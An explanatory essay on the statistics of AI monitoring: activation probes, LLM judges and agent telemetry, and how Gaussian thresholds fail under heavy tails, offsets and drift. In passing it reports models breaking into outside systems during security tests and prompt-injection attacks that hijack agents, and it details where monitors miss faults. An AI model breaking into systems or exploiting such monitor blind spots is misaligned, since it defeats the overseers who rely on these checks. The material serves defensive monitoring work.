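# Anomaly detection for monitoring AI systems when errors are biased, heavy-tailed or drifting

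## What a monitor measures and how its errors can behave

Anomaly detection means learning what normal observations look like and flagging observations that do not fit. Banks apply it to card payments, engineers apply it to turbines, and AI developers now apply it to their own systems, some of which work for hours without a person watching. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines the task for AI agents as identifying departures from normal or expected behaviour, and treats diagnosing what went wrong as a separate task.

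A monitor is any procedure that watches an AI system's inputs, internal states or outputs and can raise an alarm. Most monitors compute a score from what they watch and compare it with a limit. Many designers set that limit by assuming that scores from normal operation follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a fixed average, so that extreme scores are very rare. This assumption often fails. Extreme scores can be far more common than a bell curve allows, the average can be off by a constant amount, and small errors can accumulate over time. The monitor then raises false alarms at an unintended rate or misses the cases it was built to catch.

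### What monitors look at

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a small classifier called a probe can take as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations from one layer in the middle of the network by a list of learned weights, then averages the results over the prompt to produce a score. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The work informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini. These probes learn from labelled examples of both attacks and harmless prompts. An activation monitor can also learn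 from harmless prompts alone and score each new prompt by its distance from them, which is anomaly detection in the strict sense.

The second running example is the judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes judges in daily use at the company, where staff rely heavily on Claude Mythos Preview for coding and other work. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads records of that work afterward. One version of the judge receives only the responses, and another also receives the prompts. Each flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. For the version that receives prompts, a second stage discards 95% of the flags, leaving roughly one monitored item in 2,000. Researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) each week. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company added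 a faster monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this monitor as a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The third example is an agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a database along the way. Each step produces measurements. *BekchiAI* (2026), which presents a monitoring platform for agents, lists the tokens going in and out of each model call, the latency (how long the call took), and the name, arguments and success of each tool call. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred timed records per run, with 64 in a representative run of a database assistant. The detector in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) began with 43 numbers per step, including the logarithm of the latency,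 the length of the output and whether an error occurred. Later versions added retries and checks on the content of tool results, which brought the total to 60 numbers, and took a median of under a thousandth of a second per step.

### From a score to an alarm

An anomaly score is the number that a monitor assigns to an observation, and it is larger when the observation looks less normal. The monitor's standard of normal comes from reference data, which are observations that its operator is willing to treat as normal. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that a monitor fitted to healthy behaviour may miss changes outside the conditions its reference data sampled.

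Reference data often also provide a prediction. The residual is the observed value minus the predicted one. If an agent's database calls normally take 2.0 seconds, a call that takes 2.9 seconds has a residual of 0.9 seconds. The residual or its absolute value can serve as the anomaly score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of truly anomalous cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Both rates also depend on what counts as a case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe steps. If a task offers ten independent chances for an alarm, the false-alarm rate per task, meaning the probability of at least one false alarm, is 1 −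 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The false-alarm rate is also easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. If one task in a set of 10,000 is anomalous, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per task will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be true. This is why a second stage of filtering, like Anthropic's, is so useful. For the same reason, the 1% of traffic that Anthropic's judges flag can stand in for a false-alarm rate, provided that nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

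When a monitor follows a system over time, how quickly it detects a change also matters. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring as a stream of scores, each summarising one completed interaction. The system starts in a reference regime, where scores behave as they did in the reference data, and may leave it at an unknown time. The alarm time is when a statistic computed from the scores so far first exceeds the threshold. Detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm, and reducing false alarms usually makes it longer.

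A detection rate can also be low because runs end before the monitor has had time to detect the fault. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports detection rates of 0.38 and 0.57 for two collections of agent runs at the same false-alarm budget. Runs in the first collection typically lasted only 4 more steps after the fault began, compared with 8 in the second. When the comparison gave both the same number of steps, the rates were 0.53 and 0.56, so most of the original gap came from the difference in time available for detection.

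### Ranking without a threshold

Researchers often summarise a monitor in a single number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one anomalous case and one normal case at random. AUROC is the probability that the anomalous case has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the anomalous case and S⁻ is the score of the normal one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than guessing. The name comes from the fact that AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves through all its possible values. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold because it depends only on which case in each pair scored higher.

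AUROC is a convenient measure for research, but it is incomplete for anyone who has to run a monitor. Adding 5 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, yet a threshold fixed the day before may now flag everything. Offsets that vary between cases can lower AUROC itself. Suppose the normal passage scores 1 and the anomalous one scores 2 in one conversation, while in another they score 3 and 4. The ranking is perfect within each conversation, but when the two are pooled, the anomalous passage that scored 2 ranks below the normal passage that scored 3. Only three of the four anomalous-normal pairs are then ranked correctly, so AUROC falls to 0.75. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a deployed monitor gets one threshold for all conversations, so the relevant figure is the one pooled across them.

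Gao's experiments show that a monitor's detection rate at a fixed threshold can't be read off its AUROC, and that the gap between the two can be wide. One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the results of tool calls contain hidden instructions that try to hijack an agent. A probe on the agent's average activations reached an AUROC of 0.92 when ranking individual attempts. Gao then set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, each a set of ten attempts at the same task. At that threshold the probe detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was measured on attempts and the detection rate on cases, and 38 cases from one small model is thin evidence about activation monitors in general. On a set of high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text did better, with an AUROC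 of 0.957 and a detection rate of 64% at the 5% setting.

### Offset, noise and accumulation

Thresholds go wrong in different ways depending on how the errors behave, and a small model is enough to separate the main cases. Let e_t be the residual at step t, and split it into three parts:

e_t = b + w_t + a_t, where a_t = a_(t−1) + u_t and a_0 = 0

The first part, b, is a bias, an offset that is the same at every step. An example is a judge that grades half a point more harshly than the people who labelled the reference data. The second part, w_t, is noise that averages zero and is independent from one step to the next. Ordinary variation in network speed adds this kind of error to latency readings. The third part, a_t, is an accumulating error. At each step, it equals its previous value plus a small new error, u_t, which also averages zero. A rough example is an agent that misreads a file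 early on and bases every later step on the misreading.

The usual remedy for an unreliable reading is to average many readings, which reduces the noise from w_t but leaves b unchanged. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add, so if each w_t has standard deviation σ, the sum of n of them has standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves σ/√n, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the noise by a factor of ten. The sum also includes b n times, and dividing nb by n gives back b.

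The accumulating error a_t = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_t is a sum of t independent errors, so its standard deviation grows with time and equals √t times that of a single step. If each step's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1.0 after 100 steps. Averaging all the readings so far does not stop the growth, because late readings share the errors of early ones. In an average of n readings, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of roughly √(n/3) times that of a single step.

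The table uses an offset of 0.3, fresh noise with standard deviation 1 and a step spread of 0.1.

| Readings | Offset in the average | Spread of fresh noise in the average | Spread of accumulated error in the average | Spread of accumulated error in the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 2.0 |
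| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 5.77 | 10.0 |

An operator who knew only about the noise would think the average of 100 readings was accurate to about 0.1. Its true spread is nearly six times that, and its centre is off by 0.3. If the threshold is 3 units above the expected score, then after 900 steps the accumulated error alone has a spread as large as that margin, even though each step adds very little.

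The spread describes variation across many runs. In any single run, the accumulated error may wander up, wander down or happen to finish near zero. Over a short stretch, it looks much like a bias. Around step 400 its typical size is 2.0, but it moves by only about 0.3 over the next ten steps, so someone looking at those ten steps would see a steady offset. Unlike a bias, the accumulated error returns after a correction. Measuring b once against a trustworthy standard and subtracting it removes it permanently, but subtracting a_t brings the error back to zero only for a moment, and 100 steps later the spread is 1.0 again.

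The model is deliberately simple, and real errors need not carry forward in full. If each step kept only 90% of the previous error, the spread would level off at about 0.23. If errors did carry forward in full but the new errors averaged 0.01 instead of zero, they would add a steady trend of 1.0 every 100 steps on top of the wandering. Both trends and wandering produce drift, a gradual change over time in the distribution of what the monitor sees or of its scores. Detectors that add up small deviations are a standard way to catch it. The new errors, w_t, also need not be Gaussian. If they have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, a threshold set far out on the assumption that they are Gaussian will produce many more false alarms than planned.

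### The system's error and the monitor's error

An operator can't tell from a residual alone whether the system or the instrument measuring it has changed. If a judge's average grade for a customer-service model falls from 4.2 to 3.9, the model may be giving worse answers, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this ambiguity, which can lead an operator to look for a fault in a system that has none. Probes have a similar problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not carry over well to long ones, so a change in the length of users' prompts can distort the scores while the model works as before.

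A system can also fail without changing its monitor's readings. Hafez and colleagues describe systems that assemble each prompt from stored memory, search results and the output of other agents. Information can go missing or end up in the wrong place during assembly while every component still reports success. A monitor that counted failed tool calls would not detect the problem.

The people who review a monitor's flags also make errors. Anthropic found that its reviewers had in some cases dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anyone who counts such dismissals as false alarms will overestimate the false-alarm rate. They may then raise the threshold, which makes the monitor less sensitive to the faults that the reviewers wrongly dismissed.

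Finally, a monitor should distinguish one odd observation from a shift in the whole distribution. Xie makes this distinction for deployed language models, where a change of regime calls for a different response from an isolated error. Suppose again that an agent's database calls take 2.0 seconds on average, now with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. A threshold on single readings will catch a call of 40 seconds, though the next call may be normal. If the average instead rises gradually to 2.3 seconds, no single call looks strange. If the only error were independent noise in each call, the average of 100 calls would have a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, and a shift six times as large would be easy to detect. But if the latency readings had an error that accumulated from call to call, in steps with a standard deviation of only 0.05 seconds, the average of 100 calls would typically wander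 by about 0.29 seconds without any lasting change, and a shift of 0.3 seconds would be unremarkable.

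## What a Gaussian threshold assumes and how heavy tails break it

A common way to set a threshold is to compute the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores, then raise an alarm whenever a new score lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Real-Time Outlier Detection with Dynamic Process Limits* (2023) gives the usual justification that a Gaussian variable lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973, so the rule flags about 0.27% of normal observations.

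That figure depends on four premises:

1. Normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, at least as far out as the threshold.
2. The operator knows the mean and standard deviation of that distribution.
3. The scores are independent of one another.
4. The distribution does not change over time.

Even small violations of the last three premises matter. If the operator's estimate of the standard deviation is 20% too low, the threshold is really 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the false-alarm rate is 1.6% per score. Outliers in the reference data have the opposite effect because they inflate the estimate. If the mean moves by one standard deviation after the operator sets the threshold, the rate rises to 2.3%. Dependence between scores doesn't change the average rate per score, but it makes alarms cluster, so a calculation that assumes independence gives the wrong probability of at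 least one false alarm per task. Even when all four premises hold, a monitor that checks a thousand scores a day will raise 2.7 false alarms a day on average.

The Gaussian assumption is the hardest to check because reference data are scarcest in the tails, where the threshold is set. Of 1,000 Gaussian scores, only about three lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. An operator would need about 1.7 million scores to expect one beyond five standard deviations.

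### The same standard deviation with a heavier tail

Student's t-distribution is a convenient way to see what a heavy tail does. It is symmetric and bell-shaped like the Gaussian, but it has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, and its tails get heavier as that number falls. With 3 degrees of freedom its variance is 3, so dividing by √3 gives a variable X with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that X lies more than k standard deviations from zero, on either side, is

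P(|X| > k) = 1 − (2/π) [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)]

with the arctangent in radians. At k = 3 the bracket is 1.2490 + 0.3 = 1.5490. Multiplying by 2/π gives 0.9862, which leaves 1.38% outside the threshold.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False-alarm rate per score, Gaussian | False-alarm rate per score, Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 18.2% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4.55% | 4.05% | 0.9 |
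| 3 | 0.27% | 1.38% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 0.62% | 97 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 0.32% | 5,600 |
| 6 | 0.0000002% | 0.19% | 960,000 |

A threshold at five standard deviations from the mean produces fewer than one false alarm per million non-anomalous events if errors are Gaussian, but about 3,200 if they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. Because the two distributions also have the same mean, an operator who computes only the mean and standard deviation cannot tell them apart.

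The top two rows show that the heavy-tailed distribution produces fewer moderate deviations than the Gaussian, and that the Gaussian rule slightly overstates the false-alarm rate at two standard deviations. Assuming Gaussian scores would therefore do almost no harm in a monitor that allows 5% false alarms per score, at least if its errors looked like these. The assumption becomes a problem when the operator wants false alarms to be rare, as is usually the case for a monitor that reads millions of events.

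Raising the threshold removes far fewer false alarms when scores follow the Student-t distribution than when they are Gaussian. For large k, the Student-t probability of a score more than k standard deviations from the mean is close to 0.42/k³, so doubling the threshold removes only about seven out of eight false alarms. For a Gaussian, going from three standard deviations to six cuts them by a factor of more than a million. To get the Gaussian false-alarm rate of 0.27% with the Student-t distribution, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 5.3 standard deviations, and the monitor will then usually miss a real fault that shifts a score by four standard deviations.

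The chance of a false alarm grows quickly over a task. Suppose the scores are independent and an agent run has 64 timed records, like the database assistant's run described earlier. At three standard deviations, the chance of at least one false alarm is 16% if the scores are Gaussian and 59% if they follow the Student-t distribution.

### Skewed, multi-peaked and coarse scores

Data can also depart from a Gaussian by being skewed. Latency typically is, since a call can take far longer than usual but can't take less than zero seconds. Suppose call times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times, with a mean of 2 seconds. The standard deviation is then also 2 seconds, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 8 seconds. About 1.8% of normal calls take longer than that, roughly 14 times the 0.135% expected under a Gaussian. The lower limit is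 −4 seconds, so the monitor will never flag a call for being too fast, even if it returned instantly because the tool had failed.

Taking logarithms is a common remedy, and one of the agent detectors described earlier uses the logarithm of latency. It works well if the logarithm is close to Gaussian. If call times are exponential, it shifts the false alarms from the upper limit to the lower one. No normal call is then likely to exceed the upper limit, but 1.2% of normal calls fall below the lower one.

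When scores have several peaks, a Gaussian threshold tends instead to miss anomalies. For example, an agent's calls might take about 1 second when the answer is already stored and about 5 seconds when it is not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds around each peak. If the two cases are equally common, the overall mean is 3 seconds and the standard deviation is 2. The three-sigma rule then raises an alarm only above 9 seconds, which is 40 of the smaller standard deviations beyond the upper peak. A 3-second call, which never happens in normal operation, gets the lowest possible anomaly score.

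*Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) deals with part of this problem for control systems whose noise is a mixture of several Gaussians. It computes the probability that a reading from each component falls inside the alarm boundary, weights those probabilities by how common the components are, and subtracts the sum from 1 to get the correct false-alarm rate for a given threshold. But the detector still measures distance from the overall mean, so a reading halfway between two peaks looks normal.

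Judges add a further complication because their grades are coarse. Suppose a judge grades suspicion from 1 to 10, and gives 80% of harmless cases a 1, 12% a 2, 5% a 3, 2% a 4 and 1% a 5. The mean is 1.32 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is 3.56. The monitor flags every 4 and 5, which is 3% of harmless cases, or 22 times the Gaussian figure for one side. Raising the limit to 3.9 changes nothing, raising it to 4.1 cuts the rate to 1%, and raising it above 5 cuts the rate to zero on these data. No other rate is possible with a limit above 3.56. A different judge might give harmless cases an average of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Its limit would be 10.5 on a scale that stops at 10, so the monitor could never raise an alarm.

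### One standard deviation for several kinds of task

Pooled errors can also have heavy tails when the errors for each kind of task are Gaussian. Suppose an agent makes equal numbers of database lookups and web searches, and the monitor scores each call by its residual, which is the call's duration minus the correct average for its kind. Residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds for lookups and 1.0 seconds for searches. The average of the two variances is 0.505, so the pooled standard deviation is 0.71 seconds and a threshold of three standard deviations is 2.13 seconds.

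For lookups, this threshold is 21 standard deviations from the mean, so a lookup that takes a second too long, which is ten standard deviations, raises no alarm. For searches, the same threshold is only 2.13 standard deviations from the mean, and 3.3% of normal searches raise an alarm. The pooled false-alarm rate is 1.65% per call, six times what the operator intended, and almost all of it comes from searches. The rate also depends on the mix of calls, and would rise to 3.0% if searches grew to 90% of calls, even if neither lookups nor searches changed.

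The obvious fix is to standardise each kind of task separately. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) gives a more general version for collections of detectors that fit different distributions. Raw scores based on a fitted probability density can vary wildly from one distribution to another, so a single threshold can give different false-alarm rates. The paper replaces the raw score with a p-value, the probability of seeing something at least as unlikely under the distribution that applies to that observation. Flagging p-values below 1% then limits false alarms to 1% of observations for any distribution. This guarantee holds only if observations come from the fitted distribution, so an operator who fits a Gaussian to heavy-tailed scores gets the wrong p-values.

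A model's activations have the same pooling problem. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis equals 3 for a Gaussian, and large values indicate heavy tails. In GPT-2-style models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained in the usual way, average kurtosis ranged from 78 to 352 for tokens after the first. For the first token, it reached 1,657 in the largest model.

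Kaul and colleagues computed these kurtosis values across the network's channels (the separate numbers in its activation list) at one position in the text, and the same channels were extreme whatever the input. A channel that always has a huge value is not an anomaly, and a monitor that learns a separate mean and standard deviation for each channel can adjust for it. The measurements do rule out using one spread for all channels. Distance scores that combine many channels must also account for correlations between them. Kaul and colleagues traced the extreme channels mainly to Adam, the algorithm usually used to train such models. By changing the training algorithm and the attention mechanism, they reduced kurtosis to about 3 in the two largest models with no loss of performance. Language models can therefore be trained without this kind of heavy tail, but a monitor still has to work on models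 that have it.

### What averaging repairs

The best argument for Gaussian thresholds is the central limit theorem. If a monitor averages n independent readings from the same finite-variance distribution, the standardized average approaches a Gaussian distribution as n grows, even if the individual readings aren't Gaussian. Many monitors average their readings, including the simplest Gemini probe.

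But the theorem is a statement about any fixed number of standard deviations as n goes to infinity. It does not promise that, for the n an operator actually has, the probability of a very rare event will be even roughly right. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, give a formula, which they credit to Nagaev, that makes the gap visible. For readings with mean zero and a tail that falls off as a power of x, and under mild further conditions, the sum S of n readings satisfies

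P(S ≥ x) ≈ Q(x/(σ√n)) + n P(X > x)

where σ is the standard deviation of one reading and Q is the upper tail of a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian term covers the case where many readings are each a little high. The other term is the probability that a single reading is so large that it exceeds x by itself. Near the centre, the Gaussian term is much the larger of the two. Further out it shrinks so fast that the single large reading takes over.

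For the Student-t distribution above, the two-sided single-reading term is about 0.42/(k³√n) at k standard deviations of the sum. Averaging 100 readings therefore reduces this part of the false-alarm rate by a factor of only 10, and averaging 10,000 reduces it by a factor of 100.

| What the monitor scores | False-alarm rate at 3 standard deviations | False alarms per million at 5 standard deviations |
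|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1.38% | 3,200 |
| Average of 100 readings | 0.54% | 450 |
| Average of 10,000 readings | 0.30% | 47 |
| Exact Gaussian | 0.27% | 0.6 |

For an average of 10,000 readings, the three-sigma rule is very nearly right, but the five-sigma rule produces about 80 times as many false alarms as the Gaussian predicts. The rows for averages can be checked numerically. The characteristic function of one reading (the Fourier transform of its density) is (1 + |s|)e^(−|s|), and raising it to the power n and numerically inverting the result gives the distribution of the sum of n readings.

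The region where the Gaussian is reliable widens very slowly with n. Setting the two terms equal puts the crossover at about 3.2 standard deviations for 100 readings, 4.0 for 10,000 and 4.6 for a million. Berger and colleagues show that the crossover, measured in standard deviations, grows like the square root of the logarithm of n.

The table's figure of 450 is higher than the formula's 340 because a large reading doesn't have to cross the threshold alone if the other 99 add a little. *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics* (Burov, 2026) gives an approximation that allows for this. The approximation keeps the exact distribution for one reading, treats the rest as Gaussian, and subtracts the part that this counts more than once. For a sum of 100 readings with the same tail exponent as the Student-t distribution here, it followed the exact curve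 from the centre to the far tail, with most of the remaining error around the crossover.

Burov also tried a distribution with density ¼ exp(−√|x|), whose tail falls faster than any power of x. Even so, with 50 readings the Gaussian matched the exact curve only in the centre and fell much too quickly beyond it.

All of this assumes that readings are independent, but neighbouring tokens in a prompt share much of their context. A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore gives fewer than 10,000 independent readings, and the average will be less Gaussian than the table suggests. A high average is worth breaking down by token before anyone acts on it, because with heavy tails it may come from one odd token.

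### The price of assuming only a variance

An operator can also drop the Gaussian premise altogether. Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with mean μ and a finite standard deviation σ:

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

The bound follows from the definition of variance as the mean squared deviation. When a deviation is at least kσ, its square is at least k²σ². Such cases therefore contribute at least k²σ² times their probability to the variance. Since the variance is σ², their probability can't exceed 1/k².

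At three standard deviations the bound is 1/9, or about 11%, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. No tighter bound exists without further assumptions, since a score reaches this one if it equals its mean with probability 8/9 and lies exactly three standard deviations above or below it with probability 1/18 each. No real monitor produces scores like this. If the operator assumes that the distribution has a single peak, the bound falls to 4/(9k²), or 4.9% at three standard deviations.

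To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 0.27%, the operator must set the threshold 19 standard deviations from the mean using Chebyshev's inequality, or 13 using the single-peak version. For database calls with a mean of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5, the Gaussian rule raises an alarm at 3.5 seconds and Chebyshev's at 11.6. The extra 8 seconds protect against distributions that the operator will probably never meet, but they also mean that any fault that keeps a call under 11.6 seconds goes undetected.

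*Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that when the designer doesn't know the full distribution of the residuals, thresholds tuned as if they were Gaussian can produce far more false alarms than intended. It instead chooses the threshold for the worst distribution that has the same moments as the residuals (their mean, their variance and, if known, averages of higher powers). Each additional moment rules out some distributions and allows a tighter threshold.

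The operator has to know those moments, and heavy tails make them hard to estimate. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment, so even its estimated variance varies widely between samples. This is a good reason to set thresholds from held-out scores from normal operation, or from a curve fitted to the tail of those scores, where enough data exist.

### A test on rare language-model outputs

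The calculations so far show what heavy tails would do, but whether they matter inside a real network is an empirical question. The most direct evidence comes from work on a related problem, estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output. Both that problem and setting a threshold involve fitting a distribution to ordinary observations and using its tail to estimate a tiny probability. If the fitted distribution underestimates how often non-anomalous scores are extreme, the threshold will be too low and cause too many false alarms.

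Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a model outputs a chosen rare token. The model assigns every possible next token a number, its logit, and outputs the token with the highest one. One of their baseline methods subtracts the highest logit from the rare token's logit, estimates the mean and standard deviation of that difference from samples, and calculates how often a Gaussian with those values would reach zero. This is essentially the three-sigma argument with the threshold much further out. To get true probabilities for comparison, they ran small models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

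*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same models and reference probabilities to test a method that works on activations. The method takes 65,536 activations recorded on ordinary inputs and transforms them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance. It then fits a distribution to them and searches in rounds for activations that would produce the rare token. Each round keeps about 40% of 2,000 candidates, choosing those closest to producing the token, then replaces the rest with copies of the ones it kept and moves the copies in line with the fitted distribution. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. If the fitted distribution has thin tails, the search rarely visits the extreme activations that trigger the token.

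The standard version uses a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. In a sensitivity test, Parulekar and Liu varied that number and counted how many target tokens received an estimate at least a thousand times too low. They used the two-layer model and three input distributions, with 12 tokens per distribution and one run per token. On the hardest distribution, named hex, the results were:

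| Fitted distribution | Tokens underestimated a thousandfold or more |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

On the other two distributions, colon and english, the choice made little difference.

With 12 tokens, 92% is eleven tokens and 8% is one. The difference between eleven and zero is too large to be chance, but we can't conclude anything from one versus zero. Noise in the reference probabilities can't explain the result either. At a true probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples yield about four hits and a relative error near 48%, far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

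Some of the improvement may have come from a wider distribution rather than heavier tails. The published algorithm gives the Student-t distribution a scale of 1 without adjusting it to unit variance. If the sensitivity test did the same, the version with 3 degrees of freedom had a variance of 3, compared with 1 for the Gaussian. A comparison at equal variance, like the one in the Student-t calculation above, would separate the two effects. The models are also very small, with one to four layers, and the inputs are strings of independently drawn tokens. Nobody has yet repeated the test on a large model with natural prompts.

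Still, the contrast between hex and the other two distributions is a warning. An operator who checked a Gaussian model on english would have found no problem and could then have used it on hex, where it failed for nearly every token.

Failed assumptions can also push the estimate up. The strongest baseline in the comparison splits each rescaled activation into a part that points toward the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different activations as if the two were independent. This turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones with very little extra computation. But rescaling only removes correlation, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². The baseline's estimates were systematically too high, most of all for the rarest tokens. A threshold set from such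 overestimates would be too high, and the operator would see reassuringly few false alarms while real anomalies passed below it.

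## Gaussian distance scores on a model's internal activations

The thresholds discussed so far apply to a single number, but a network's activations form a list of a thousand numbers or more. A common way to reduce the list to one score is to fit a Gaussian distribution to the activations of normal inputs and measure how far a new input's activations lie from the distribution's centre. The Gaussian assumption affects the score, and it also affects the threshold if the operator uses Gaussian theory to set it.

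### The Mahalanobis distance

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, set out the usual form of the score for an image classifier. It starts from z, the list of d activations that the network computes for an input in the layer just before its output. Researchers call these activations features. The reference data are N inputs with known classes, N_c of them in class c. The monitor computes the mean of each class:

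μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ z_i, summed over the inputs i in class c

It then subtracts from each reference input the mean of its own class, and pools what remains into one covariance matrix V, which all classes share:

V = (1/N) Σ (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ, summed over all inputs

The diagonal of V holds the variance of each feature within classes, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class c is

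D_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the anomaly score is the smallest D_c² over all classes. A monitor without classes, such as one fitted to harmless prompts, uses a single mean.

With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many, it helps to split the deviation z − μ_c along the eigenvectors of V, which are perpendicular directions in which the features vary without correlation. If a_i is the deviation along direction i and λ_i is the variance there, then

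D² = a_1²/λ_1 + a_2²/λ_2 + … + a_d²/λ_d

If the features of a class are Gaussian with covariance V, each a_i/√λ_i is an independent standard Gaussian. The sum of their d squares then follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d, so an operator could take a threshold from a chi-squared table. This distribution applies to the distance from an input to its own class when the mean and covariance are known exactly. The smallest distance over all classes is never larger than that distance.

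A two-dimensional example shows why the covariance matters. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Input A is (2, 2) and input B is (1, −1).

| Input | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | Share of Gaussian inputs with a larger Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 | 12% |
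| B (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 0.0045% |

A is twice as far from the mean as B in ordinary distance. But A lies along the diagonal where the features usually vary, with variance 1.9, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 8/1.9 = 4.2. B lies across that diagonal, where the variance is only 0.1, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2/0.1 = 20. A monitor that checked each feature separately would not flag B, since neither value is more than one standard deviation from its mean.

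Directions with little variance therefore have a large weight in the score. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the score for several image models using only some of the directions. For one model, most of the detection performance came from the low-variance directions. Other models came close to their best results with a few high-variance directions.

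### What a thousand dimensions change

The image model SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. Under the chi-squared law, the squared distance from a normal input to its class mean averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the distance itself is about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Almost all normal inputs therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, not close to it, and a monitor raises an alarm when an input falls outside the shell.

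The same effect should keep the norm (length) of the feature vector nearly constant. If the features are Gaussian with zero mean and equal variance in all 1,024 directions, the norm varies by only about 2% from input to input. If most of the variance lies in about twenty directions, the norm varies by about 16%.

This makes the score very sensitive to any variation that the features share. If all of an ordinary input's deviations are 10% larger than usual, perhaps because the picture has high contrast, its squared distance rises by 21%, from 1,024 to 1,239. That is almost five standard deviations above the mean. With only one feature, the same change would hardly matter.

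The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For 1,024 features it contains 524,800 distinct numbers, and with fewer reference inputs than features the estimate has no inverse. Even with more inputs than features, the reference inputs get smaller distances on average than new normal inputs do, because the monitor computed the estimate V from those same reference inputs. If the data are Gaussian with a known mean, the squared distances of the N reference inputs average d, the number of features, while those of new normal inputs average d × N/(N − d − 1).

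| Reference inputs | Average squared distance, reference inputs | Average squared distance, new normal inputs | Excess, in chi-squared standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,050 | 23 |
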